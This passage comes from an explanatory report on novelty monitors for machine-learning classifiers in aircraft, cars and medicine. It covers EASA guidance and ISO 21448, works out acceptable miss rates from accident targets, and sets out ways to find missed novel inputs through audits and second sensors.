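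For now, EASA also will not accept machine-learning components that contain items at development assurance levels A or B, the two strictest for aircraft equipment. It says this is because there is little operating experience with the guidance and there is still no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, the agency released a draft of Issue 03 of the guidance, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Monitors in such systems cannot always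 rely on alerting a pilot as a fallback.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the 2025 proposal addresses how a system behaves on data from outside its intended domain. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep records. The proposal would not allow certified systems to learn during operation, which seems to exclude monitors that update themselves in flight. Developers could still retrain a monitor on the ground and release the new version through a controlled change.

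The agency leaves the choice of method open. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions the authorities might ask applicants, including how they will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

### Cars

A classifier can misread sign 277.1 even when its chips and software work exactly as the engineers built them. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault in the electronics or software, because the specification has a gap or the technology has reached its limits. One of its examples is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification left it out. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 26262, for faults in electronics and software.

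To address novelty, the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios directly. For the unknown ones, they must estimate the remaining risk and document the results. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, summarises the goal as showing that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones.

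The developer decides what "sufficiently" means. ISO allows a qualitative or quantitative criterion for acceptable risk, and its examples use letters in place of numbers, such as one accident per X kilometres or no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours. The standard's predecessor, ISO (2019), lists an annex with a worked example of an acceptable false-alarm rate, but for emergency braking systems rather than novelty monitors.

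Detection comes in through the fallback. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes the standard as stressing that a system should detect when it has left its ODD and then respond safely. ISO's own examples of events that call for a response are leaving the ODD and a sensor blocked by ice. Who has to respond depends on the level of automation:

| Level of automation | Who watches the road | Who handles the fallback | ODD |
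|---|---|---|---|
| 1: driver assistance | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | Unlimited |

A level 5 car can never leave its operational design domain (ODD), so a check on operating conditions has nothing to detect. Every new sign or animal is then an unfamiliar input inside the ODD, which is the harder case for a monitor.

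ISO also uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for weaknesses that cause harm only in combination. A missed novel input seems to fit this term, because the classifier names the wrong class and the monitor doesn't flag the input. In ISO's example of a driving assistant with a camera that watches the driver, one condition makes the assistant steer wrongly and another makes the camera miss that the driver is inattentive. With a novelty monitor, a single unfamiliar sign can cause both failures at once, so a safety argument that treats them as independent would underestimate the risk.

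The 2022 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* added a clause on what developers should do after release, including watching for new problems in the field. It is still the current edition. A second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to a listing for the standard.

### From a risk target to a miss rate

A single miss rate for all systems would make little sense, because a miss does far more harm in some systems than in others. But a developer who has set a limit on accidents can calculate the miss rate it implies:

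highest acceptable miss rate = R / (λ · h)

Here R is the acceptable number of accidents per kilometre from missed novel objects, λ is the number of novel objects the car meets per kilometre, and h is the share of misses that lead to an accident. (The formula leaves out accidents that false alarms cause.)

Suppose the limit is one such accident in 100 million kilometres, the car meets a novel object every 1,000 kilometres, and one miss in 1,000 ends in an accident. The monitor can miss at most 1% of novel objects and stay within the limit. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 separate encounters without a miss, or 300,000 kilometres of driving. If one miss in 100 ends in an accident, the allowed miss rate falls to 0.1%, and the test grows to about 3 million kilometres.

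Testing the whole car would avoid estimating λ and h, but it would require about 300 million kilometres without an accident of this kind. The shorter test's reliability depends on those two estimates, which concern objects that the developer may never have seen. Similarly, when an aviation safety assessment needs numbers, EASA expects the applicant's performance figures to give a conservative estimate of how often the machine-learning part will fail.

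### What field data contain

Most published miss rates come from laboratory tests. The overview by Schotschneider and colleagues covers 16 methods, all tested on research datasets or in simulation.

The hospital studies described earlier counted large numbers of alarms from monitors in use, but these were vital-sign monitors, not novelty monitors. The counts cover only alarms, so they leave out cases in which a patient got worse and no alarm sounded.

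Misses are usually discovered through their consequences. In the Tesla investigation, the evidence that the camera monitor had failed was nine crashes. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from the crashes, because the number of times the cameras had a poor view is unknown. That number includes the times the monitor failed and the driver drove on without crashing.

As in the brain-scan example, people investigate alarms but rarely check accepted inputs, and the log records a miss the same way as a correct acceptance. An engineer who tunes the monitor to reduce logged errors will tend to loosen the threshold, because the log shows every false alarm but hardly any misses.

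Finding misses requires recording everything, because a recorder that saved pictures only after an alarm would discard the evidence of every miss. EASA expects recording to continue for as long as the system is operating, with enough detail to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around any deviation. Someone must then examine the recordings to find the misses. EASA also suggests comparing the inputs in service with the original assumptions about the ODD. This can reveal a gradual drift, but probably not a new sign that makes up one input in 1,000, since that barely changes the overall distribution.

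### Auditing accepted inputs

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of the accepted inputs, but misses are rare among them. In the worked example on thresholds, a million inputs included 1,000 novel ones. At the middle setting, the monitor accepted about 932,000 inputs, including 67 novel ones, so only about one accepted input in 14,000 was a miss.

The table shows what audits of different sizes could establish. The last column assumes that people have also checked all the alarms and found 933 to be correct.

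| Accepted inputs checked | Chance of finding none of the 67 misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate if the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 23% |
| 50,000 | 2.5% | 6% |

Even if an audit of 1,000 accepted inputs found no misses, the monitor could still be missing three-quarters of all novel inputs. Up to 0.3% of the accepted inputs could be misses, which is about 2,800 inputs, three times as many as the monitor caught. Checking 50,000 inputs at ten seconds each would take about 140 hours. A manufacturer with a large fleet could do this, but would have to repeat it whenever a new version of the classifier changed its features or the monitor's scores.

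The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they mislabel one in 1,000 familiar inputs as novel, they will report about 14 false misses for every real one. A second person should therefore check each reported miss.

Engineers can find more misses for the same effort by checking more of the inputs that the monitor barely accepted. In the example, where the threshold is a familiarity score of 1.5, inputs scoring between 1.5 and 2 make up about 10% of accepted inputs but two-thirds of the misses. An hour spent checking this group finds between six and seven times as many misses as an hour spent on a random sample. The audit still has to include some inputs with higher scores, because the most troublesome novel inputs are those with very high familiarity scores. Each of the higher-scoring inputs in the audit must also be given more weight in the estimate.

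### Comparing with a second source

A second sensor can do some of the searching. For example, a laser scanner may detect a solid object where the camera's classifier has reported open road, and people then need to examine only the disagreements. The monitor's recall can be estimated as

recall ≈ novel objects that both detected / novel objects that the second sensor detected

Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 novel objects, of which the monitor catches 700 and the second sensor catches 500. If the two are independent, both catch 350 of the same objects. The monitor's estimated catch rate is then 350/500, or 70%, which matches its true rate of 700/1,000. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

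The estimate is too favourable if both sensors tend to detect the same easy objects. If they have 450 objects in common, the estimated recall is 90% and the estimated miss rate is 10%, although the true miss rate is still 30%. This is likely in practice, since a large animal close to the car is easier for any sensor to detect than a small one far away. The problem would probably be worse with a second camera than with a laser scanner, because darkness and glare affect both cameras. The estimated miss rate is therefore best read as a lower limit, unless evidence shows that the two sensors fail on different objects.

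In medicine, the later diagnosis can be the second source. If a classifier labelled a scan "normal" and a surgeon later found a tumour, the hospital can check whether the monitor accepted the scan. This takes little extra work, but it covers only patients who came back or had further tests, and the answer may take months.

Stored recordings also let engineers measure a monitor's miss rate on the road, but only for a kind of novelty that someone has already identified. To check how its monitor had handled sign 277.1, for example, a carmaker could ask the road authorities where the signs stand and retrieve every recording of a car passing one. This sample doesn't depend on the monitor's verdict, so it includes misses and correct alarms in their true proportions. If the monitor had accepted the sign on 60 of 200 passes, its miss rate would be 30%. If those 200 passes covered only 40 signs, the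 uncertainty would be closer to that of a test with 40 inputs.
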